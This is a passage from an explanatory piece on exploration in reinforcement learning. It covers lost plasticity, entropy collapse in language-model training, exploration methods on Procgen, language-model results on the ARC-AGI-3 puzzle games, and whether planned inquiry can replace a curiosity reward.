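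AgarCL shows that plasticity may achieve little by itself. In an easier version of the game with more food, standard PPO began to deteriorate before 100 million frames. Mohamed and colleagues added continual backpropagation and two similar methods. None of the resulting agents deteriorated in this way, but none became good at the game, and in the harder version there was little sign of learning. The researchers didn't check whether lost plasticity had caused PPO's decline, and they used standard settings for the added methods. Even an agent with a plastic network has to find informative experience to learn from, and the researchers suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and working out which past actions led to a later reward.

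### Falling entropy in language models

Language models also lose variety during reinforcement learning. In one common form, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A model's policy spread is its entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens.

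Each round of training tends to reduce entropy. When an approach works, training makes the model more likely to use it, so the model tries fewer alternatives in the next round. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loop in a model that learned to use a search tool. The model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple formula fits the relationship between a model's performance R and its entropy H:

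$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b are fitted to the model and its training. Since entropy can't fall below 0, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when it has no variety left. When H is small, e^H is close to 1 + H, so performance rises almost in proportion to the drop in entropy. Cui and colleagues saw this pattern in eleven models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

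When σ shrinks in a Gaussian policy like the ant's, gradients grow and updates become unstable. Language models have nearly the opposite problem. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) explains that their gradients shrink as they become certain. If a model gives the same answer every time, training has no different answers to compare. The same problem arises if Cursor Tab always or never shows a suggestion.

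The ceiling applies to training that does nothing to preserve entropy, and developers can raise it. Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens that the model already favours and that also turn out well, and they limited the updates on those tokens. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to the method for users of a training library, this improved average results over the standard method by 2.0% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 6.4% for one with 32 billion. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a model trained in the standard way stopped improving after around 175 steps, about when its entropy ran out, while a model whose entropy the researchers kept stable went on improving.

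More entropy isn't always better. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that too much of it obscures the useful signal with noise, and that a popular method for preventing entropy collapse didn't stop progress from stalling later. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy doesn't reliably predict performance on most benchmarks, because the relationship varies greatly from task to task. The formula is therefore a useful summary of particular training runs, but not a general law.

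These studies are also an imperfect parallel to the Slippery Ant because the models practised the same kind of problem throughout. A plateau shows only that they stopped improving at that kind of problem. To show a loss of plasticity, researchers would have to give the trained model a new kind of task and compare its progress with that of a copy that has had less training.

### Starting again from a fresh copy

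A developer can replace a network that has lost plasticity. Dohare and colleagues say the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. This removes any damage the old network had suffered, but for a large language model it may cost millions of dollars each time.

Agents that learn continuously can reset their networks at regular intervals and relearn from stored experience. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's tests, resets every 200,000 steps were the most effective remedy for noisy observations. But a newly reset agent performs badly until it has relearned its task, which could be dangerous in a working robot.

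*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this drop by using two networks. One controls the robot while the other learns in the background from the same stored experience. At fixed intervals they switch roles, and the network that was controlling the robot is reset and starts learning again. An untrained network controls the robot only at the beginning. On four simulated tasks, AltNet's average performance throughout training was about 38% higher than that of ordinary SAC and 12% higher than with ordinary resets. Its advantage remained when the two networks together were no larger than one ordinary network. Training the second network does require extra computation.

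Another option is to keep several older policies. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) store around 256 policies for each learned task, all of which do the task well but in different ways. When a new task arrives, their system briefly tries a varied selection of them and continues training from the one that seems most adaptable. In small grid worlds, agents using this method learned more tasks and recovered old skills faster. The best policy for an old task was often not the best starting point for a new one. A developer who saves only the final version of an agent may therefore be discarding better starting points for the next task.

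Like regular retraining, none of these methods can supply experience that the agent never collected.

The loss of plasticity from narrow exploration, at least, looks avoidable. The developer can keep σ from shrinking, reset it before the agent has to learn something new, or train a replacement agent in the background. If these methods work as well for large models as for small simulated robots, a developer who gives up exploration after training will spend more on computing, but users need not get a worse product. The extra expense is hard to estimate. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of plasticity in large language models impossible because it would need thousands of training runs, each costing millions of dollars.

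## Game levels not seen in training: why committed policies fail

The ant and the robot arm had time to learn from each new situation, but an agent with fixed weights has to handle an unfamiliar one with the policy it already has. Researchers often test this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games from OpenAI. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes how a program generates a nearly endless supply of levels for each game, with different layouts, artwork and object positions. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game, then plays new ones with no further training.

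In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the agent must find coloured keys and open the matching locks to reach a gem. Finishing a level of either game earns 10 points and failing earns nothing, so an average of 8.3 means the agent finished 83% of levels.

Agents often do much worse on new levels than on the ones they trained on. This can be partly because their policy is committed, meaning it always chooses the same action in the same situation. If a committed agent walks into a wall and the screen doesn't change, it walks into the wall again.

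### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map and go straight to the right enclosure. In training, the robot sees the same few maps so often that it learns to read them perfectly, so it has no reason to peek. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by peeking, even though peeking was the worse choice in every zoo where it trained.

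The map contains all the information the robot needs, but a robot that can't read it reliably is still uncertain where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as if part of the world were hidden. At the start of each new level, chance picks one world, M, from all the worlds that fit the agent's training experience, D, and the agent doesn't find out which. If the agent's initial beliefs are accurate, the expected score of a policy π on new levels is

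$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where J_M(π) is its score in world M. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters, and "epistemic" indicates that the obstacle is the agent's own lack of knowledge.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far, because a failed attempt is evidence about which environment the agent is in. If the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to be partly random. On a familiar level, the agent has already learned what works, so ordinary training gives it no incentive to learn to adapt after failures or to act randomly.

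### Guessing until right

A small example shows how much these habits can matter. Its last step uses a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derived, but the example isn't theirs. Suppose an agent is justifiably 60% sure that a picture shows a cat and 40% sure that it shows a dog, and it may keep guessing until it is right.

If it always guesses "cat", it is right at once in 60% of cases and never succeeds in the other 40%. If it switches after a failure, it needs one guess in 60% of cases and two in 40%, an average of 1.4. An agent without memory can only guess at random. If it says "cat" with probability x, the average number of guesses is

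$$\frac{0.6}{x}+\frac{0.4}{1-x}$$

The rule says that the agent should choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here, the probability x of choosing the likelier answer is about 0.55, and the agent needs about 1.98 guesses on average, compared with 2 if it tosses a fair coin. Randomness prevents the agent from getting stuck forever, but remembering the failed guess is much better.

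Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their agent trained on 10,000 pictures, lost a point for each wrong guess and had at most 20 guesses per picture. Before training, they gave it a record of every possible guess on every training picture, so any failure on new pictures couldn't be due to too little exploration in training. On new pictures, it either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer.

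The experiment compared the learned policy with two alternatives. One followed the same policy for the first guess and then guessed at random. The other used a separate classifier to rank the categories and worked down the list. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both alternatives did better on new ones. So even perfect exploration during training may not be enough if the agent can't adjust its behavior afterwards.

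*ECHO* (2026) proves that for any number of turns d, there is a task in which a policy that uses evidence from earlier turns always succeeds, while a policy that ignores it succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d). With ten turns, that probability is at most about 0.2%. The paper constructs these tasks for the proof, so they illustrate the worst case rather than the typical loss.

### Removing the randomness from a trained policy

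In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested what happens on new Procgen levels when an agent acts without its usual randomness, as many deployed agents do. He trained PPO agents on eight games and tested each agent twice with the same weights on the same levels, once drawing actions from the policy's probabilities and once always taking the most probable action. He also tested an agent that chose its actions completely at random. The table shows results for four of the games.

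| Game | Random buttons | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the trained agents scored five times as much as random play, but when they committed to their top choice, they did worse than random in all six runs. Committing helped in FruitBot, so a developer can't assume that removing randomness is either harmless or harmful.

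Keshari suspects that committed agents repeat failing sequences of moves that random play would eventually escape. He checked another explanation, that the policy splits the probability of one move among several buttons with the same effect. Committed agents still did poorly when he added up the probabilities of those buttons, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't prove the first. The agents had also trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount, and many of their preferences were still weak, so a fully trained agent may lose less by committing. Even after 25 million steps, though, committed agents remained below random play in Heist.

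Randomness also had limits in Heist, where drawing actions from the policy worked much better than committing but no better than pressing buttons at random.

### Randomness only where the agent is unsure

Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly. Their example is a branching path with the goal at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose a side at random at the first junction and then keep going the same way, which reaches the goal on half of its trips. If there are ten junctions and the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later ones, it reaches the goal on only about 19% of trips (0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19).

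Their method, LEEP, is designed to make the agent random only where it is unsure. It trains four networks on different but overlapping samples of the training levels, and penalises each one for departing from their combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the networks gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When the networks favour the same action, the agent usually takes it, and when they favour different actions, it chooses among them at random.

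With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about as well on BigFish. In a harder version of the Maze test with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started with. LEEP's score did not decline this way.

Later tests were less favourable. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran LEEP on all 16 games. It still beat PPO in Maze and Heist, but in StarPilot, a shooting game, it scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9. LEEP also did poorly on StarPilot's training levels, so it had failed to learn the game.

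### Exploring when an ensemble disagrees

Random moves are also a slow way to search a maze, so Zisselman and colleagues trained a separate network with memory just to explore. They rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different from those it had already seen in the same episode, and it learned to visit almost every part of a maze.

The skill of exploring carried over to new levels surprisingly well. After the explorer trained on 200 mazes, its results on those mazes and on new ones differed by 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for an agent trained to reach the cheese. The researchers argue that an agent can memorise the route to the reward in each training maze, while exploration is more varied and harder to memorise. A simple rule for exploring, such as following the left-hand wall, works in many mazes.

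The full agent, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten networks trained on the task. At each step, every network proposes an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. If not, the explorer takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a place where the networks agree again. The number of steps is random so that the agent doesn't bounce back and forth between two positions.

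ExpGen finished 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels, while PPO finished 56% and 24%. ExpGen's weights are fixed after training, so deleting the curiosity reward at release would not change its behavior. But if the developers removed the exploration policy, the agent would have no policy to follow when its networks chose different actions.

With the best settings, training one network on the task reward plus the curiosity reward improved on PPO in Maze but fell short of ExpGen. ExpGen also had a way of recognising when to explore, so the curiosity reward in training doesn't fully explain its advantage in Maze.

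### What exploring in training leaves behind

Some benefits of exploration remain after a developer switches it off. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a five-by-five grid, always starting in the same corner, then tested them from another corner. One agent explored by taking random actions, while the other received a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Both quickly learned the best route from the training corner, but only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new one. The first agent did far worse even when it took random actions 90% of the time in training.

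In the tests, both agents always took the action they rated highest. The second agent's advantage came entirely from what it had learned about squares it didn't need in training. A hospital robot that explored the basement in training can likewise use what it learned if someone later sends it there, even if it no longer explores.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows how wide exploration can also help in places that no agent could have visited in training, unlike the squares in the grid test. The agent trains in four small worlds, each with its own background colour and starting point, and has to reach the centre. If it sees only the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts which way to go, so the agent can learn to follow the colour and fail when the background is white. If it trains from every position in all four worlds,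 colour no longer predicts the right move.

Exploring more in training can also do harm. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to an agent's training data, it did slightly better in new layouts but judged how good each situation was less accurately. They got better results by letting the agent explore at the start of each training episode and then learn to finish the task from wherever it ended up. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on this method, reports mixed results on Procgen.

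Jiang and colleagues developed a larger-scale method called EDE. It trains several predictors of future reward and steers the agent towards actions for which their predictions differ. Parallel copies of the agent explore to different degrees, so some keep exploring throughout training. EDE's median score on Procgen was almost three times that of the method it builds on. The next table compares EDE with ExpGen on new levels, after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The PPO scores come from Zisselman and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues report similar ones.

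| Game | PPO | EDE, which explores more in training | ExpGen, which explores when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.9 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 13.3 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 0.7 | 8.0 |

The two methods do well in different games. In BigFish, the agent eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. This rule works on every level, and varied practice helps the agent learn it. In Maze and Heist, the right route is different on each level, and an agent that misjudges it has to search. EDE scored 7.2 on the Heist levels it trained on but only 1.5 on new ones. According to Keshari, EDE took just 5% of its actions at random during testing, which may have left it stuck in some mazes, although neither paper tests this.

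The methods also differ in other ways, so the table is only a rough measure of how much each kind of exploration helps. It does suggest that an agent that explores widely in training and then stops exploring will keep much of the benefit in some games and little in others.

### Is enough varied training a substitute?

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on enough zoos would learn to read any map and no longer need to peek. Perhaps developers can make exploration after release unnecessary by training agents on more levels.

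More variety in the training levels helps, but more practice on the same levels may not. When Keshari trained the Heist agents for longer, with a different training set-up, their score on the training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94. Their score on new levels rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still about the same as random play.

Variety in training also makes mistakes rarer, but no less serious. Suppose the agent that guesses between "cat" and "dog" has at most 20 guesses. When it is 60% sure, it makes 8 wrong guesses on average if it never switches and 0.4 if it switches after a wrong guess. If better training makes it 99% sure, these averages fall to 0.2 and 0.01, so the committed agent still makes 20 times as many mistakes. Whether that matters depends on how serious the remaining failures are. A game developer might ignore a 1% failure rate, but a hospital might not accept that rate if each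 failure means a robot pushes at a locked door all night.

In some tasks, training can't supply the information an agent needs. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a game with an invisible path that changes every episode. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. No amount of training can reveal the next path, so the agent can only learn to search, remember which steps were safe, and try again.

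Varied training can teach an agent to explore. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring, on bandit problems and small grid worlds. The agents still learned to seek information when the tasks had a common structure and the agents could remember what happened. Removing either the structure or the memory eliminated the exploration. So varied training may remove the need for a curiosity reward, but it does so by producing an agent that explores.

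An agent with memory can still fail on new levels. Zisselman and colleagues trained one on 128 mazes, with the walls and the cheese hidden from it. It finished 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as random play on new ones. Such an agent can work out which training maze it is in by bumping into walls, but that doesn't help in a maze it has never seen.

Good demonstrations can make up for some of the missing variety. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded people playing Maze and Heist while they could see only their immediate surroundings, so they had to explore. A network trained to copy these players did better on new levels than one trained to copy players who could see everything, although both networks saw the full screen. The same approach helped a real robot fit pegs into holes of unfamiliar shapes. One term in the paper's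 limit on the expected loss grows as

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where I measures how much the demonstrators know about the particular task and m is the number of tasks they demonstrate. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as collecting four times as many tasks. This works only if the demonstrators can still complete the tasks with less information.

Recent work also applies the argument of Ghosh and colleagues outside games. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies it to agents that learn from recorded data and plan when they act, and *Beyond Markovian* (2025) to language models that reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a language model that never reconsiders its answer, because correcting a mistake takes extra tokens. If training instead treats the model as uncertain about the problem it faces, trying another approach can be worth the extra tokens. Whether language models explore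 well in new games, such as those of ARC-AGI-3, is a separate question.

All of these test-time methods assume that the agent can recover from a wrong move. In Maze, a wrong turn wastes only a few steps, but a robot may break something. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding a second ensemble to ExpGen that predicts how much worse each action is than the alternatives, so that the agent can avoid actions that its members consistently rate as unsafe. They didn't test this, and it would protect the agent only from dangers that the ensemble had learned to recognise.

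## ARC-AGI-3: exploring an unfamiliar game with fixed weights

A Procgen agent in a new maze has already been trained to look for cheese. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), tests large language models through general-purpose interfaces like those that paying customers use. The models' weights stay fixed, so a good score requires in-episode exploration. A developer who practises train-then-fix needs the same kind of exploration from an agent between releases.

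### How the games work

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. The player responds by pressing one of a few keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players have to rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that one thing can be inside or outside another. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

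One of the games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, played tu93 in a run where it could also write and execute code.

1. Astra started with movement and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It added a program containing the rules for combat.
3. It wrote another to model the moving patrols.
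4. It used a further program to compare its predictions with what actually appeared on the grid. A mismatch would mean that one of its rules was wrong or missing.

In another game, s5i5, Astra kept written notes. By the eighth level, the notes listed which cells to click to rotate or resize parts of the picture, the current length of each part, and the order in which to change them.

Random button presses, which helped some committed agents in Procgen, achieve little in ARC-AGI-3. The designers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. Even in the tutorial level of one game, ls20, random play wins only once in 355 attempts.

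### What an exploratory move costs

Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the benchmark sets a baseline, h, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model that finishes in a actions scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where the benchmark caps h/a at 1.15. If the baseline is 30 actions, a model that takes 60 scores 25%. The test cuts the model off at five times the baseline, here 150 actions, when finishing would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

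Moves made to learn the rules are counted the same as moves towards the goal, but thinking isn't counted. A model can therefore use fewer moves by working out as much as possible from what it has already seen.

A preview competition in the summer of 2025 penalized agents less for trying everything than the current rules do. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the competition ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The winning program, which scored 12.58%, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and searched among those. Under the current rules, a search like that would usually run out of actions.

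The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 published games.

### The scores rose within months

The table shows results on a separate set of 55 unpublished games. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, while the adapted setup uses the memory features each company built for its own model.

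| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

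ARC Prize had expected models that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. On the adapted setup, though, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These counts include exploring and carrying out the solution, so we can't tell how many actions Astra used for each. But Astra could hardly have finished in about half the usual number of actions if it had explored wastefully.

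### What a model has to remember

The two setups differ mostly in memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the published games. ARC Prize's setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model could see at most about 42 frames. By comparison, Astra's notes on s5i5 come from after frame 200.

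OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI made the two changes one after the other but published scores only for the combination, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier explanation for models' low scores, because some of what looked like bad reasoning may have been caused by forgetting. ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributes their scores to recurring reasoning errors.

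GPT-6 Astra's results support the same conclusion. Users can choose how much the model reasons before each move. On the standard setup, it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% and 98.6%, respectively. Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory, and it mattered little once the model could remember. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to save, so most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from better handling of the game's history.

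Even with memory, the older GPT-5.6 Sol lost most of the available points on the published games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised its score to 95.4% without changing its weights. Their software makes the model decide which objects and quantities to track, write the game's rules as a program, check that program against everything that has happened, and use it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. The 95.4% is somewhat inflated, because they reran any game where the model scored below 80, allowing it more reasoning, and kept the better score. Still, the same weights scored 13%, 38% and 95% in three setups, so a low score on an exploration test can reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself.

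ARC Prize wants to compare models and, according to The Decoder, defended the standard setup because settings specific to one company would make the comparison less fair. The adapted scores are more informative about what a deployed agent loses, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

### No curiosity reward during the test

After each action, the model sees only the new frame and the current level number, not its score. It gets no reward for novelty or for improving its predictions. The standard prompt tells it that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to learn the rules to win, so its experiments fit the description of planned inquiry.

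This is encouraging for a developer with a finished model, because an agent can explore a new situation with fixed weights and no curiosity reward at the time. The Procgen agents often needed a separate network or added randomness to explore new levels, while GPT-6 Astra needed only its context and a good way of managing it.

We can't tell from the scores how the model learned to explore. A curiosity reward may have produced habits during training that would remain in the test, but training on task reward alone could also have produced them, as it did in Rentschler and Roberts's small agents. The scores therefore support turning a curiosity reward off after training much more strongly than leaving it out from the start.

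### Practice on similar games

The companies may also have trained their models on games like these. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies trained models on puzzles like those in the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, which used still pictures. A company can have a model invent millions of new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it.

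ARC-AGI-3's designers made the unpublished games harder than the published ones and deliberately different from them, so that memorising the published games wouldn't be enough. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games could still have learned a general routine for testing controls and looking for a goal. Using that routine would be real exploration, and a developer might consider it worth the extra training. But the scores would then be a less reliable guide to how well the model explores outside grid games, such as in an unfamiliar hospital wing.

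One early result suggests that some of the ability existed before the benchmark's full release. Researchers at Duke University used three of the games to develop software that let a model search its own history with code, and ARC Prize then tested it on other games. In a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0% either way, so the ability was evidently uneven across games. Opus 4.6 was already on the market when the full set came out, although a few preview games had been public since the previous summer.

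### From one game to months of work

ARC Prize (2026) explained at the launch that a model has to carry what it learns in a game through increasingly difficult levels. Almost nothing carries over between games, because the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. This makes each game a better test of exploration, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether a model builds on its discoveries from one task to the next. To do that, a model would need the kind of notes or retraining that products like Cursor rely on.

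The games are also short. People who completed one typically took about eight minutes. Summaries that preserve everything important from a few hundred moves may lose a great deal over months, and neither OpenAI's experiment nor the benchmark tests that. Mistakes rarely do lasting harm in the games, since a player who spoils a level can usually try again, but a robot that tests an unfamiliar valve may not get a second attempt.

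ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the results impressive but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems in open-ended tasks.

Because the rules of each game are fixed, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model notices that its knowledge is outdated. At the start of a game, the model has no successful routine, so it gives up little by experimenting, and any rule it discovers stays true. The greedy hospital robot already has a routine that works, in a building that can change. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still, in the robot's place, never check the basement. To test for this, the designers could let a model win the same level many times, then open a shorter route without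 any visible sign on the old one, much as Sutton did in his second maze.

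## An AI that invents solar cells: can planned inquiry replace a curiosity reward?

Planned inquiry could lead the hospital robot back to the basement without any curiosity reward, and Steven Byrnes expects a capable enough agent to inquire this way routinely. His series on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), revised in January 2026, is about AGI that learns roughly as a human brain does. Such an agent starts out knowing nothing. Byrnes thinks it needs a curiosity reward early in training, because it can't yet know which information is useful, or even that information is useful at all.

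Byrnes then imagines the same agent much later, when it knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It still looks for new information and surprises, but only because it has learned from experience that this helps. The agent no longer needs the curiosity reward, so the developers can probably turn it off. Doing so might even help, because the reward doesn't favor useful subjects. In Byrnes's example, a curious agent keeps finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology altogether.

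Nobody has built such an agent, so nobody has tested the proposal directly. It depends on at least three premises:

1. The agent can estimate what a piece of information is worth to its task.
2. The task runs long enough for the information to pay for itself.
3. The agent can foresee which questions matter.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has found a material that might improve the cell. If it works, it is worth $1 million. A full prototype costs $400,000, and a $50,000 preliminary test would show for certain whether the material works. The agent can drop the material, build the prototype now, or test first and build only if the result is good.

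| Chance that the material works | Average gain from building now | Average gain from testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$350,000 | −$20,000 | Drop it |
| 30% | −$100,000 | $130,000 | Test |
| 60% | $200,000 | $310,000 | Test |
| 95% | $550,000 | $520,000 | Build now |

The value of information is the difference between what the agent can expect with the information and what it can expect without it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrystalJev*, use this idea to decide which hypothetical crystals deserve further computation. If a success is worth 1, an attempt costs c and the chance of success is p, a perfect test is worth

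$$\min\{\,p(1-c),\; (1-p)c\,\}$$

If the agent would otherwise drop the material, the test can catch a success, for an expected gain of p(1 − c). If the agent would otherwise build, the test can save the cost of a failed prototype, for an expected gain of (1 − p)c. A test that costs k is worth running only when p is between k/(1 − c) and 1 − k/c. In the solar-cell example, that range is about 8% to 87.5%.

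Most real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one passes 80% of good materials and 20% of bad ones. At a 30% chance of success, testing first is still the best choice, but the average gain falls from $130,000 to $38,000. At a 10% chance, the test is worthless even if it is free. A pass would raise the chance of success only to 31%, and the prototype isn't worth building below 40%, so the agent would drop the material whatever the result. Planned inquiry gives no value to information that can't change a decision, so it would skip the test. A curiosity reward for learning would still encourage the agent to run it, because the agent would learn something from the result.

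### Can the agent estimate what information is worth?

The estimate of the value of information doesn't have to be very good. Kang and colleagues use a fast neural network to predict whether a crystal is stable, and a slower simulation, which costs about 30 times as much, can correct the prediction. They asked which candidates to simulate if there is only enough money for a tenth of them. Choosing the candidates most likely to be stable gave at most 4% of the benefit of simulating every candidate, because those were going to be attempted anyway. Choosing the ones closest to the break-even point, where an attempt is only just worthwhile, gave more than three quarters of the benefit. When an attempt cost half as much as a success was worth, measuring the distance from break-even did about as well as estimating the full value of information. When attempts cost more, the full estimate did clearly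 better.

New kinds of candidates were harder to forecast. The researchers generated 8,000 new crystals, recorded their forecasts and then checked a random sample with a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes much more computation. About 5.7% of the sample proved stable. Eight different networks all overstated the number of stable crystals, by 16% to 39%, but still ranked the candidates well. A few hundred results from the new crystals corrected the bias more reliably than any method that used no new results.

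When a system chose its own candidates and corrected its estimates using only those, it erred in the other direction, underestimating the number of stable crystals left in the pool by 76–80%. Like the greedy video recommender, a solar-cell agent that learned only from its own choices would also need outside results, such as tests of randomly chosen materials. An agent that understood this bias could plan such tests without a curiosity reward. But if a developer removed the reward and also cut the tests that looked unpromising, planned inquiry would lose the results it relies on.

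Language models seem worse at judging their own uncertainty than at reasoning about it. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave models a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. Opening a box to check it shrinks the eventual prize by a fixed proportion. A small model that was told the probabilities could follow the best strategy, which is to keep checking the most likely box until one is likely enough to be worth guessing.

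In the same paper, Ding and colleagues also had models answer questions about obscure facts, with the option of searching first. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly unaided and an 80% chance after a search, and searching reduces the reward by 10%, it should search, because 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, which is more than 0.6. But this calculation needs an accurate estimate of the model's unaided chance, and the model's stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average. The researchers cut the error to about 3 points by correcting the estimates with a separate set of questions whose answers they knew. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the task didn't teach the models to weigh the benefit of searching against the reduction in reward properly. The researchers think that long training on such questions is more likely to make a model memorise facts than improve its confidence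 estimates.

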